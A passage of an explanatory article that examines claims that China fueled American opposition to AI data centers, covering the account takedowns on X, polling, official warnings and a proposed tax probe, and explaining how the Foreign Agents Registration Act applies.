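After X's announcement in August, Axios ran the headline "China is secretly fueling America's data center rage", but X had not shown that its 200 accounts had fueled any of the opposition. The article itself was much more careful, calling organic opposition "very real" and noting that both Democratic and Republican officials were backing moratoriums. In YouGov's poll, 60% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans said that new data centers were bad for the country.

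On 14 September President Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, reported that two days later the Justice Department warned people that they could face criminal liability if they furthered a foreign power's goals in public activities, including demonstrations, without notifying the government. Klippenstein believes the warning was aimed at opponents of AI, but it named no particular protests.

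On 23 September Moolenaar and Jason Smith, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, urged the tax authorities to investigate funding for opponents of data centers. According to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026), they alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using both tax-exempt organisations and social media. The quoted phrase implies that China was adding to opposition that already existed, which is closer to the evidence than Trump's version.

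An investigation of Singham's network could still be worthwhile. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work for a foreign government or other foreign interest to register, and tax records and messages might show whether anyone in the network should have registered. The law covers people who act at a foreign party's order or request, or under its direction or control, so a Prichard resident who worries about electricity bills isn't a foreign agent just because a fake account on X made the same complaint.
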